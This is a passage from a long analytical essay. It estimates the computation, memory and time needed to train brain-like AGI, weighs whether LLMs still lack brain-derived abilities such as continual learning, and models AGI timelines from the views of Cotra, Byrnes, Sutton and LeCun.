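$$\frac{10^{24}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{9} \text{ chip-seconds} \approx 79 \text{ chip-years}.$$

A thousand chips would finish in 29 days and cost about $1.4 million, at an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour. Newer chips reduce the time more than the cost, because their rent is higher. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast, so a thousand would take about 13 days and cost about $1.2 million at $4 per chip-hour. Cotra's figure for the same computation at 2019 prices was about $10 million.

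The answer depends far more on the brain estimate than on the chip:

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Thirty years of it (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $10^{22}$ | 7 hours | $14,000 |
| $10^{14}$ | $10^{23}$ | 3 days | $140,000 |
| $10^{15}$ | $10^{24}$ | 29 days | $1.4 million |
| $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ | 8 years | $140 million |
| $10^{21}$ | $10^{30}$ | 79,000 years | $1.4 trillion |

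AI companies already use more computation than most of these rows require. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and that of xAI's Grok 4 (2025) at about $5 \times 10^{26}$. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, that is enough for 20 childhoods and 500 childhoods respectively. A single childhood at that rate would fall below the $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP at which some laws begin to regulate a model more strictly.

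So if Carlsmith's main range is right, a large company could afford the computation even at the top of that range, but a hobbyist could only near the bottom.

### Why Cotra gave the lifetime anchor 5%

Cotra did not think $10^{24}$ FLOP would be enough. She multiplied it by about 1,000, because things that people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and then ruled out the cheapest outcomes. According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, this raised her median to about $10^{28}$ FLOP, which would cost $14 billion at the prices above. Even then she gave the anchor little weight compared with the others:

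| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback within minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| The same, feedback within hours or days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| The same, feedback over weeks to years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| All the computation by nervous systems during evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

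The last 10% covered the possibility that all of these estimates were too low. "Feedback" here means how much experience a learner needs before it can tell whether a change to its weights helped. The founder with her business plan would be in the row with the longest delay.

Cotra had two main reasons for the 5%. First, neural networks in 2020 needed far more data than a person takes in, so a network could learn from a lifetime's computation only if it was unusually small and got feedback within seconds. Second, DeepMind had already used about $10^{23}$ FLOP on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and several companies could have paid for ten or a hundred times as much. If that much computation were enough, she reasoned, somebody would probably have done it already.

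In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes answers that both reasons concern the wrong algorithm. A machine that learned by the brain's rule should need about as much data as a brain, and companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is already a figure for computers. On one estimate of chip efficiency, running at that speed would take 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times what a brain uses. Multiplying by another 1,000 because machines are less efficient than nature would give 200 megawatts, which makes no sense.

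This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that Cotra made a mistake. She asked what training would take with the methods of 2020, and set aside the kind of breakthrough that Byrnes assumes. He concedes that "disagree" may be the wrong word. Companies have since trained LLMs with hundreds of times $10^{24}$ FLOP without getting a system that runs a company unaided, so Cotra was right to expect that current methods would need more computation.

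Her larger mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that she expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one paper about image recognition. The actual rate for leading AI systems was closer to 200% a year, which means efficiency roughly tripled annually. According to the retrospective, this came from steady improvement, without the sudden changes of method that some of her critics had predicted.

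### Whether one gaming card is enough

Byrnes's estimate is much lower than Carlsmith's. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* he gives a 75% chance that one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card sold in 2022, could run an AGI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC bought in 2033 could run one at at least a fifth of human speed. By AGI he means a system that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Both numbers assume that programmers have had about three years to improve the software since the method became widely known.

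He reaches that conclusion by choosing the low end of each range. He thinks $10^{14}$ synapses is a much better guess than $10^{15}$, because the higher figure comes from an unexplained number in a talk and from rounding up several numbers at once. He prefers a firing rate near 0.1 spikes per second and one operation per spike. That gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, and the card can do $8.3 \times 10^{13}$.

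He then argues that even this is probably far too high, because copying what neurons do is a slow way to run their algorithm. As with the lobster's gut rhythm, one line of code may do the work of many neurons. His other example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly had trouble reaching full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Looser imitations, with patches for particular games, ran well on 25-megahertz PCs.

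Byrnes guesses that running the brain's algorithm directly, instead of simulating its neurons, would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits he gives no justification for the number. It could be right for circuits that produce rhythms and wrong for the cortex. The saving would be enormous if the cortex uses thousands of neurons for what a program can do in one line, but there would be hardly any if most of its spikes carry something the algorithm needs. Nobody can tell which is the case before they have the algorithm.

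Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a much higher estimate. When Byrnes wrote his post in 2023, the median of 108 forecasts was that an AI that matches people would need $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, or about 3,600 gaming cards, five years after such an AI was first demonstrated. Byrnes suspects the forecasters expected bigger versions of existing systems, with no important new ideas.

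The saving matters more for training. At $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, thirty years of experience comes to $10^{23}$ FLOP, which would take the gaming card 38 years. But Byrnes claims in *Foom & Doom 1* that such a card would probably be enough to train an AGI from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that LLMs took in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Google's PaLM, an LLM from that year, took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The card could do a thousandth of that in just under a year.

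So Byrnes needs to cut the computing needed for a childhood by a factor of about 40. A shorter childhood would provide some of that reduction, as he points out that the best 15-year-olds program better than most adults. The rest would have to come from his unjustified factor of 100 or from later improvements. Tripling efficiency every year for three years would give a factor of 27, but that rate comes from LLMs, and evolution may already have made the easy improvements to the brain.

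### Memory and bandwidth

Simulating a brain takes memory as well as arithmetic. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation whose synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. According to Carlsmith, Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

Byrnes thinks an AGI would need only about 10 gigabytes to store what it knows. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, might compress to 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it holds a hundred times as much language and general knowledge as any person, so a person would need one gigabyte for this knowledge. He thinks this knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, which makes 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. As a check, storing 100 bits every second for 25 years also comes to about 10 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read 1,000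 gigabytes per second, so it could read everything the AGI knows 100 times a second.

In 2024 Byrnes raised the estimate to as much as 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his conclusion, but 100 gigabytes doesn't fit on the card. The builder would need five cards, or would have to fetch much of the data from the PC's main memory over a far slower connection. Byrnes could reply that most memories are inactive at any moment. People often fail to notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend reminds them of the drawing, so the brain can't be searching everything it knows all the time.

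A brain's storage capacity also differs from the amount it has stored. If every synapse can store 4.7 bits, as the measurements in the rat's hippocampus suggested, then $10^{14}$ synapses can hold about 59 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 2,400 gaming graphics cards. Byrnes accepts that the spare capacity may be important for learning. He suggests that the cortex faintly tracks a vast number of guesses about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one of them builds up. But he expects this to matter for under 1% of the brain's signals, so most of the work could use much less storage.

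Jacob Cannell, who criticised a draft of the post, estimated that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of the memory required. He thinks there is a trade-off between storing knowledge compactly and using it with little computation. In the digit reader, for example, reusing one patch of nine weights across the whole picture saves memory, but the computer still has to do all 6,084 multiplications.

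The speed of memory may be a worse problem than its size. Graphics cards reach their advertised speeds when they fetch a weight once and use it many times. If the digit reader classifies 1,000 pictures together, it uses each weight it fetches in 1,000 multiplications. A brain-like AGI with a single stream of experience would have only one input at a time. A commenter on Byrnes's post calculated that such an AGI might need to fetch about one byte for every operation. At $10^{14}$ operations per second, that is $10^{14}$ bytes per second, or 100 times what the gaming card can deliver.

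Running many copies together would help only if the copies shared their weights. Copies of today's LLMs can do this because their weights usually stay the same while people use them. AGIs that each learn from their own experience couldn't, unless the builder kept what each one learned in a small separate store.

The same commenter pointed out that most pairs of neurons aren't connected, while graphics cards work best on networks where everything connects to everything. The simplest way to run a brain on such a card would be to fill in the missing connections with zeros and update the whole network perhaps 100 times a second. The commenter estimated that this would take $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. A program that handled only real spikes would do far less arithmetic, but it would have to jump around in memory, which these cards do badly.

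Engineers already have methods for skipping idle units, but whether these would help depends on the algorithm. Byrnes thinks future programmers will have many options, and he doubts that the brain's way of storing things saves much arithmetic. He estimates that GPT-3 uses about a tenth as many operations per "thought" as the brain's language areas. A commenter redid the calculation and found the two roughly equal.

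One gaming card probably won't be enough for the first working versions. A safer guess is between several cards and a thousand.

A thousand data-centre chips would cost $2,000 an hour at the rent assumed above. A large company could easily pay that to train one system, but the system would have to think many times faster than a person to be cheap labour.

### Failed runs and slow experience

The estimate of the computing power needed for one childhood also assumes that the first attempt works. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes guesses that one or two full-length runs and many smaller experiments could be enough. He points to GPT-3, which he believes needed only one full run because its developers had worked out the settings on smaller models. But those developers already had smaller models that worked, which the first people to try a new algorithm would lack.

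The builders could at least stop a bad run early. If simulating the brain takes $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, two simulated years take two days on 1,000 H100s and cost about $93,000. If the cortex had ten innate settings with two plausible values each, trying every combination for two simulated years would take 1,024 runs and cost about $95 million. A sensible search would need far fewer runs, but early results could mislead the builders. The chimpanzee Gua kept up with the Kelloggs' son on many tests at first, and the important difference between them appeared later.

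Time could be a tighter limit than money. Fitting thirty years into 29 days means running the simulated brain at about 400 times human speed. Developers speed up LLM training by processing different texts on many chips at once and combining the results. A single life is harder to divide, because what a child learns on Tuesday depends on what she learned on Monday. Several copies of the simulated brain could perhaps go through different days at the same time and combine what they learned, but nobody knows whether the brain's learning rule would allow it.

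The alternative is to divide the brain among the chips, which then have to exchange signals very quickly. One published comparison implied that the supercomputers of 2015 could not quite pass messages fast enough to simulate a brain even at normal speed. Byrnes argues that it overstated the problem by treating nearly every signal as a message between chips. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, most connections would begin and end on the same chip, and he roughly calculates that traffic between chips would fall about a thousandfold. He also notes that AlphaStar's training used $10^{23}$ FLOP in 14 days, so a system that could be divided among chips equally well could finish $10^{24}$ in 140 days.

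Faster chips don't speed up learning if the AGI has to wait for things to happen in the real world. Byrnes expects it to learn mostly from videos, books and virtual reality, all of which a computer can speed up, with a little real-world practice at the end. He thinks a little would be enough because people who grew up in the real world quickly learn to get around in a virtual one, and the reverse should also work.

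That is plausible for moving around and for factual knowledge. It is less plausible for skills that depend on how other people react, because a video doesn't respond to what the learner does, and a simulated customer is only as realistic as its programmer made it. If a tenth of the thirty years had to happen in real time, training would take at least three years, however many chips the builder bought.

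## Whether AI still needs what the brain has

Byrnes's fifth premise is that the brain's learning algorithm would give AI something it lacks. Engineers have built systems that write software and prove theorems without knowing how the cortex learns, so the premise needs more support than it did ten years ago. It fails if LLMs can reach AGI with larger models and more training, or if engineers supply whatever LLMs lack without help from neuroscience.

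### Learning from less data

Children learn language from far fewer words than LLMs do. A child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or about 90 million at most by the age of 13. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) that Yann LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, says a typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, each roughly a word. That is over 200,000 times as many words as a child hears by 13.

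A similar gap appeared in games, though the example dates from 2019. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* points out that AlphaStar first had to imitate human players of StarCraft II, then needed 60,000 years of practice against itself to compete with the best of them. A professional who trains eight hours a day for ten years accumulates a little over three years of playing time.

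LeCun uses his figure to make a different point. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that her optic nerves carry 2 megabytes per second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}.$$

The largest LLMs are trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which come to 90 terabytes at three bytes each. The child has seen about as much data, and LeCun concludes that text alone will never be enough. But if bytes are the right measure, the brain isn't especially efficient with data, which undermines one of the main reasons for wanting its algorithm. Bytes are probably a poor measure, because a wall looks much the same from one second to the next, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason.

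The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest, tests how far ordinary methods can close the gap in language. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. In the first year, 2023, the winning entries beat models trained on trillions of words on the contest's tests, which mostly cover grammar and simple language tasks. Many other entrants tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy text first, which mostly didn't help. The winners used a modified transformer and ordinary backpropagation, but they went over the same text far more often than a child hears the same conversation. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes over the text.

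In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on recordings from a single child, who sometimes wore a head camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1% of his waking life in that period. The network learned to match what the camera saw with what people were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's videos, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. A similar network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet scored 67%. With pictures from elsewhere, the network trained on the child's recordings scored only about 35%. In 2025 Xueyi Ke and colleagues found that some of its units recognised objects whose names it had never learned, so it had learned more than the word test measured.

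Both projects used backpropagation, so a network doesn't need the cortex's learning rule to learn some grammar, or the names of some objects, from a childlike amount of data. But a 13-year-old can also plan a party and notice that her teacher is upset, and nobody has got a BabyLM model to do anything like that. A better algorithm might be what's missing, but so might innate rewards, or the experience of acting in the world, which these networks never had.

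### Learning on the job

Wasting data matters much more when one customer wants a model to learn something true only of her business than when a company can train a model once and sell it to millions of people.

Developers normally freeze an LLM's weights before they release it. The model can still use its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and other software can save notes or search documents for it. Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal-difference learning, doesn't count this as learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he finds it strange that people expect PhD-level expertise from something that stops learning when it starts work. Javed, his former student and the co-founder of their company Oak Lab, mentions two partial exceptions, both made by the coding company Cursor. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users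 and then updates the weights in one large batch, so a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

If a network instead updates on one example at a time, it damages what it learned before. Sutton calls this "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size. In the example of the two watering holes, one safe visit to the second pool cut the predicted danger at the lion's pool from 1 to 5/9. Suppose the weight for "tree" could change ten times as easily as the weights for "water" and "reeds", which the animal has relied on before. The correction of 2/3 would then split into 5/9 for the tree and 1/18 each for the water and reeds. The predicted danger at the lion's pool would fall only to

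$$1 - 2 \times \tfrac{1}{18} = \tfrac{8}{9}.$$

The right step sizes are hard to find, and the network would have to learn them along with everything else. Sutton also wants to keep adding new units with random weights, because an ordinary network starts with a lot of random variety and gradually uses it up. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch to benefit from these methods. The solution is still mostly a plan, and he and Sutton hope to make the methods work together in the next couple of years.

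Byrnes sets a higher standard in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), where he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He argues that no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert, because she would need the twenty years of learning. He also imagines sealing a group of human geniuses in a virtual world for a century. They would come out with new sciences, but he doubts that LLMs with frozen weights would, however long their context windows.

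Byrnes's argument starts with a transformer trained to predict each move of another program as that program learns an Atari game over a million updates. The transformer's developers then freeze its weights. To imitate the program, it would have to reproduce with fixed weights what the program achieved by changing its own weights a million times. An ideal learner that considered every possible program could discover the learning algorithm and run it, but a transformer can find only what a transformer with fixed weights can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the results of a long learning process is to run that process.

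This is convincing against anyone who thinks that imitation and a longer context window are enough. But Byrnes calls it a narrow point, and it doesn't rule out adding a separate process that updates an LLM's weights. One commenter brought up Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana announced in February 2026. A second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to an LLM's weights, to estimate the result of thousands of training steps. Byrnes replied that this was a cool idea but not "real" continual learning. Another commenter objected that a system could fill a database with the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks and still not meet his definition. That is true, but the system would first have to work out what the textbooks should say, which is harder than storing it.

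Byrnes also doubts that an LLM could read a huge textbook on a completely unfamiliar science and then criticise and extend the field. In 2024 Google tried something a bit like this with Kalamang, a language that has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears online. It gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences, and the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit came from the book's example translations and very little from its explanations of grammar. Their finding fits Byrnes's view fairly well, though it concerns 2024 models.

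### Whether imitation is the wrong start

Byrnes thinks LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but limits them to about what humans already know. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says they won't reach superintelligence, even with images and video, further reinforcement learning or anything else, "not soon, not ever". He doesn't defend this claim there, and expects people will find out fairly soon who is right.

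In an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton objected that an LLM learns what a person would say in a situation, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it does something. The animal can compare its prediction with the result and correct itself. Patel answered that developers now give LLMs goals, such as solving hard maths problems, by training them with reinforcement learning. Sutton considers maths a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of each step, while the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned.

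Patel then asked why developers couldn't start with an LLM and add learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly, because researchers get attached to it and lose to methods that scale better. Go supports him, since DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating people and AlphaZero later beat it without imitating anyone. AlphaStar is a counterexample, because it couldn't learn StarCraft without data from human games.

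LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other messy data to predict the results of actions, and then use those predictions to plan. At an event in April, he called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He told students in Paris in September that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). His point about text applies less to current systems than to those of a few years ago, because developers now also train them on images and by trial and error.

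Beren Millidge, a co-author of the paper on prospective configuration, takes almost the opposite view and has written that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If the cortex is mainly a large network that learns to predict its input, LLMs already do the same kind of thing. Engineers have also designed several alternatives to the transformer that perform about as well, which suggests that the details of the design matter less than the model's size and training data. But these designs all learn by backpropagation from similar text, so they could share a limitation that a different kind of learner wouldn't have.

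People who expect LLMs to reach AGI can accept that LLMs learn less efficiently than brains and argue that developers make up for it. Training on nearly everything people have written means that few situations are completely new to the model, a long context window holds the information it needs for the current task, and reinforcement learning teaches it things that no text contains. This works best when there is plenty of data or a quick way to check answers. Javed asks who would make the training data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. The argument for LLMs is much stronger if AI can make that data too.

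### The record in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the length of task a model can complete about half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on software tasks in February, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

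In the same update, the models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has helped most with coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer. It's harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

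In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter pieces of real research there than the benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He used little data from Anthropic because it has released less.

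METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, with access to the company's data. They estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2.

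METR calls these numbers very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust its judgment. The index of progress also covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants. So the work still needs engineers, but they are doing a smaller share of it.

The maths results are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI can't go beyond what humans already know. In late November Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is Byrnes's example of a hard problem that may have a short answer. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A newsletter is weak evidence for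 such a big claim, and mathematicians would still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis.

If the proof is correct, a problem that people had failed to solve for over 160 years was solved soon after machines could do much of the work. The same could happen with the cortex's algorithm. But mathematicians can use Lean to check whether a proof is right, and neuroscientists have nothing like it. The closest they could get is to run a proposed rule and see whether it learns as a brain does, which would be slow.

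The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests something closer to what Byrnes means by figuring things out. It puts a player into unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best AI systems scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March. Since then, purpose-built software has sharply raised scores on individual games. If that software mainly helps a model keep track of what it has tried, good notes can replace some learning in the weights, at least in a short game. Notes alone are not enough for a career, because it lasts longer.

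### How the predictions have fared

The people who expected fast progress from LLMs have often been too cautious. In January Cotra predicted that the longest tasks on METR's chart would take an expert about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that they would take less than 40. The result, about a working week, is near the top of her range, although METR's tasks have changed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration. Forecasts of what AI would do in ordinary research have done worse, if Naam's data are representative.

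Some of the critics' specific predictions were wrong. In 2022 LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a far more advanced LLM wouldn't learn it. Within about a year, LLMs were answering such questions correctly. Byrnes's ceiling also looks doubtful if LLMs are solving famous open problems, although he could reply that reinforcement learning solved them and that it works only where a computer can check the answer. That is reasonable, but it makes his position harder to test as developers find ways to check more kinds of work.

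His test, whether an AI can build a company to $1 billion in revenue by itself, is at least clear. No AI is known to have passed it. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. The models have become much better since, but even very successful founders usually need several years to reach $1 billion, so a model released this autumn couldn't have passed yet even if it were good enough. Most capable people would fail too. A more useful test for the next year or two would be whether an AI can run an ordinary small business at a profit for twelve months without anyone stepping in.

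Patel made a related argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks AI has had little effect outside coding because it lacks abilities, and that blaming companies' slow adoption of new technology is an excuse. He quotes Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants find a place in the economy quickly. An employer doesn't need a research project to make use of a capable new colleague. Byrnes adds in *Foom & Doom 1* that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, while most people assume an AI could do so only after someone, human or AI, had developed new software.

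### Other ways to get what is missing

Even if LLMs lack important abilities, as critics argue, AI may not need to get them the way the brain does. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of the exact words or pixels, and learns by backpropagation. Sutton treats animals as a source of inspiration but doesn't require AI to work as they do. He told Patel that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, but his own plan is to improve backpropagation.

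Neuroscientists disagree about how much biology would help AI. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, Thomas Naselaris of the University of Minnesota says AI researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence". Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University thinks adding biological detail would help AI reason. His team found in preliminary work that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. The team has also proposed that signals like the brain's neuromodulators, chemicals that spread widely and adjust how whole circuits behave, could help a network learn continually. An engineer could use either idea without knowing the cortex's learning rule.

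Byrnes's best argument is still that the cortex exists, which proves that some algorithm can learn for decades from one person's experience. Nobody has yet shown that JEPA or Sutton's methods can do the same. But the cortex doesn't prove that its algorithm is the only one that can, or the easiest to find.

Neuroscience could probably add more for some abilities than for others. Engineers have several ideas of their own for preventing forgetting, and might well manage without copying the hippocampus. They have made less progress on getting AI to learn as much as a child does from as little language, so a better learning rule from the cortex could be valuable there. In METR's results, AI's clearest weakness is judgment when feedback is slow or vague, and the founder needs that judgment for her business plan. Unfortunately, neuroscientists know least about how the brain makes such judgments.

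LLMs might also find the missing algorithm themselves. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that they will help only as much as other research tools, such as Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that they already help more than that, at least with AI research. Byrnes says he isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery, because he is mainly concerned with what happens afterwards. But it matters for the timing, because waiting for neuroscientists could take decades, and AI might shorten the search.

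## When AGI would arrive, and how sudden it would be

A forecast for brain-like AGI has to cover three intervals: the time until somebody works out the algorithm, the time engineers then need to build a system that learns about as well as a person, and the time until that system or its successors go far beyond people, if they do. The last two can overlap, because Byrnes measures takeoff from the point when an AI of the new kind is clearly relevant to AGI, which could be before it matches a human.

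### How long the search might take

In June 2025, Byrnes gave a range of 5 to 25 years for the arrival of superintelligence, or 2030 to 2050. He expects the later stages to go so quickly that the algorithm would need to be found only slightly earlier.

His reasons in *Foom & Doom 1* are fairly loose, as he admits. LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and part of those five years went into building data centres and training experts, which he thinks a brain-like AGI wouldn't need. Deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. But given where the research stands, he doubts that anyone will finish within five years, and he doesn't rule out more than 25.

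The LLM example is weaker than it looks because the five years began after the main discovery, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The example shows how fast people can improve a method they already have, but not how long it takes to find one.

Flourish is more optimistic. SiliconANGLE reported that it has a five-year target, which would mean a breakthrough by 2031. A company that depends on investors has a reason to name a date soon enough for them to wait. Hawkins has been trying to turn Mountcastle's idea into software since the mid-2000s, and so far the work has led to a program that recognises household objects. Neuroscientists who expect to need centuries are usually talking about understanding the whole brain, so their estimate doesn't directly contradict the others.

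With so little to go on, it helps to compare these opinions with a crude rule. If people have searched for $n$ years without success, and nothing else is known, the chance that they succeed in the next $m$ years is roughly

$$\frac{m}{n+m}.$$

Counting from Mountcastle's essay of 1978 gives $n = 48$. The chance of success is then 17% within 10 years and 29% within 20.

The rule treats all years alike, but the amount of work done each year has grown. If the rule is applied to effort instead of years, it gives a 50% chance of success by the time the total work done so far has doubled. Astera and Flourish alone have raised or promised about $2 billion, while Byrnes puts everything spent so far at "billions", so the total could plausibly double within 20 years. An even chance within 20 years is therefore a defensible guess, but a somewhat generous one. Someone who gives each of the first three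 premises an 80% chance gets only a 51% chance that the search ever succeeds, so to reach an even chance within 20 years, they would have to expect that success, if it comes at all, will almost certainly come by then.

### Adding the neuroscience route to a forecast

A second route to AGI makes an early date more likely, even if that route is slower. Suppose, purely for illustration, that other methods, mainly LLMs and their descendants, have a 60% chance of producing AGI by 2036, and that the neuroscience route has a 50% chance of producing it within 20 years, at a constant rate.

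At a constant rate, the chance that the neuroscience route has not succeeded halves every 20 years. After 10 years it is $0.5^{10/20} \approx 0.71$, which leaves a 29% chance of success by 2036. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.40 \times 0.71 \approx 0.72.$$

So the neuroscience route adds 12 percentage points. If the other methods also progress at a constant rate, it brings the median date for AGI forward from about seven and a half years away to about five and a half.

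Other assumptions change the result by a few points:

| Assumption | Neuroscience route by 2036 | Either route by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent routes, constant rate | 29% | 72% |
| No chance before 2031, then a constant rate | 21% | 68% |
| The even chance is only for finding the algorithm, and building takes two more years | 24% | 70% |
| Neuroscience does better when other methods succeed (40% against 13%) | 29% | 65% |
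| Neuroscience does better when other methods fail (40% against 22%) | 29% | 76% |

The last two rows differ because neuroscience adds to the total only in cases where everything else has failed. If $q$ is the chance that neuroscience succeeds in those cases, the total is $0.6 + 0.4q$.

$q$ could be low for two reasons. Better AI helps neuroscientists trace neurons and test theories, so if LLMs disappoint, neuroscientists will have worse tools. A war or strict regulation could also stop both routes at once. But if LLMs stalled, many investors and researchers would look for another approach, and the brain is an obvious place to look. A low $q$ seems a little more likely, because the improved tools already exist and investment hasn't shifted on any large scale.

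The choice of 60% matters more than any of this. If Byrnes is right that LLMs will never reach AGI, the chance for other methods might be 10%, which would bring the total down to 36%. His argument therefore implies a later date for AGI than many people in AI now expect, although he is known for warning that it could arrive suddenly.

LLMs could also reach AGI before neuroscience does. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding each year, independent of the other, other methods produce the first AGI by 2036 in about 52% of cases and neuroscience does in about 20%. If another method came first, a later discovery about the cortex would not change the date of the first AGI. The discovery could still matter a great deal if the first AGI needed a data centre and the brain's algorithm ran on a few chips. The first AGI might well make that discovery itself.

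### From understanding to a working system

After the discovery, developers would still have to implement the algorithm in software, spread it across many chips, scale it up from a toy model to the size of a human cortex, and train it. Byrnes expects much of the first two steps to happen before the field attracts attention. People working on toy models of the cortex already try to make them run efficiently on ordinary chips, so he thinks programmers will have made the easy improvements by the time a model does anything impressive.

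This is quite likely if the discovery comes from people writing code, but less likely if it comes from studying brain tissue. A laboratory that worked out the learning rule from tissue would have a description in terms of dendrites and chemical signals, and would still have to find out which details a program can leave out.

*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that training from random weights to adult level would take a couple of weeks. Byrnes reasons that nobody would start a year-long run if a few months of programming could make it much shorter. He assumes that a machine can learn at least 100 times as fast as a person by thinking faster, taking in several streams of experience at once, and skipping the parts of a human childhood that are useless for an AGI. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips.

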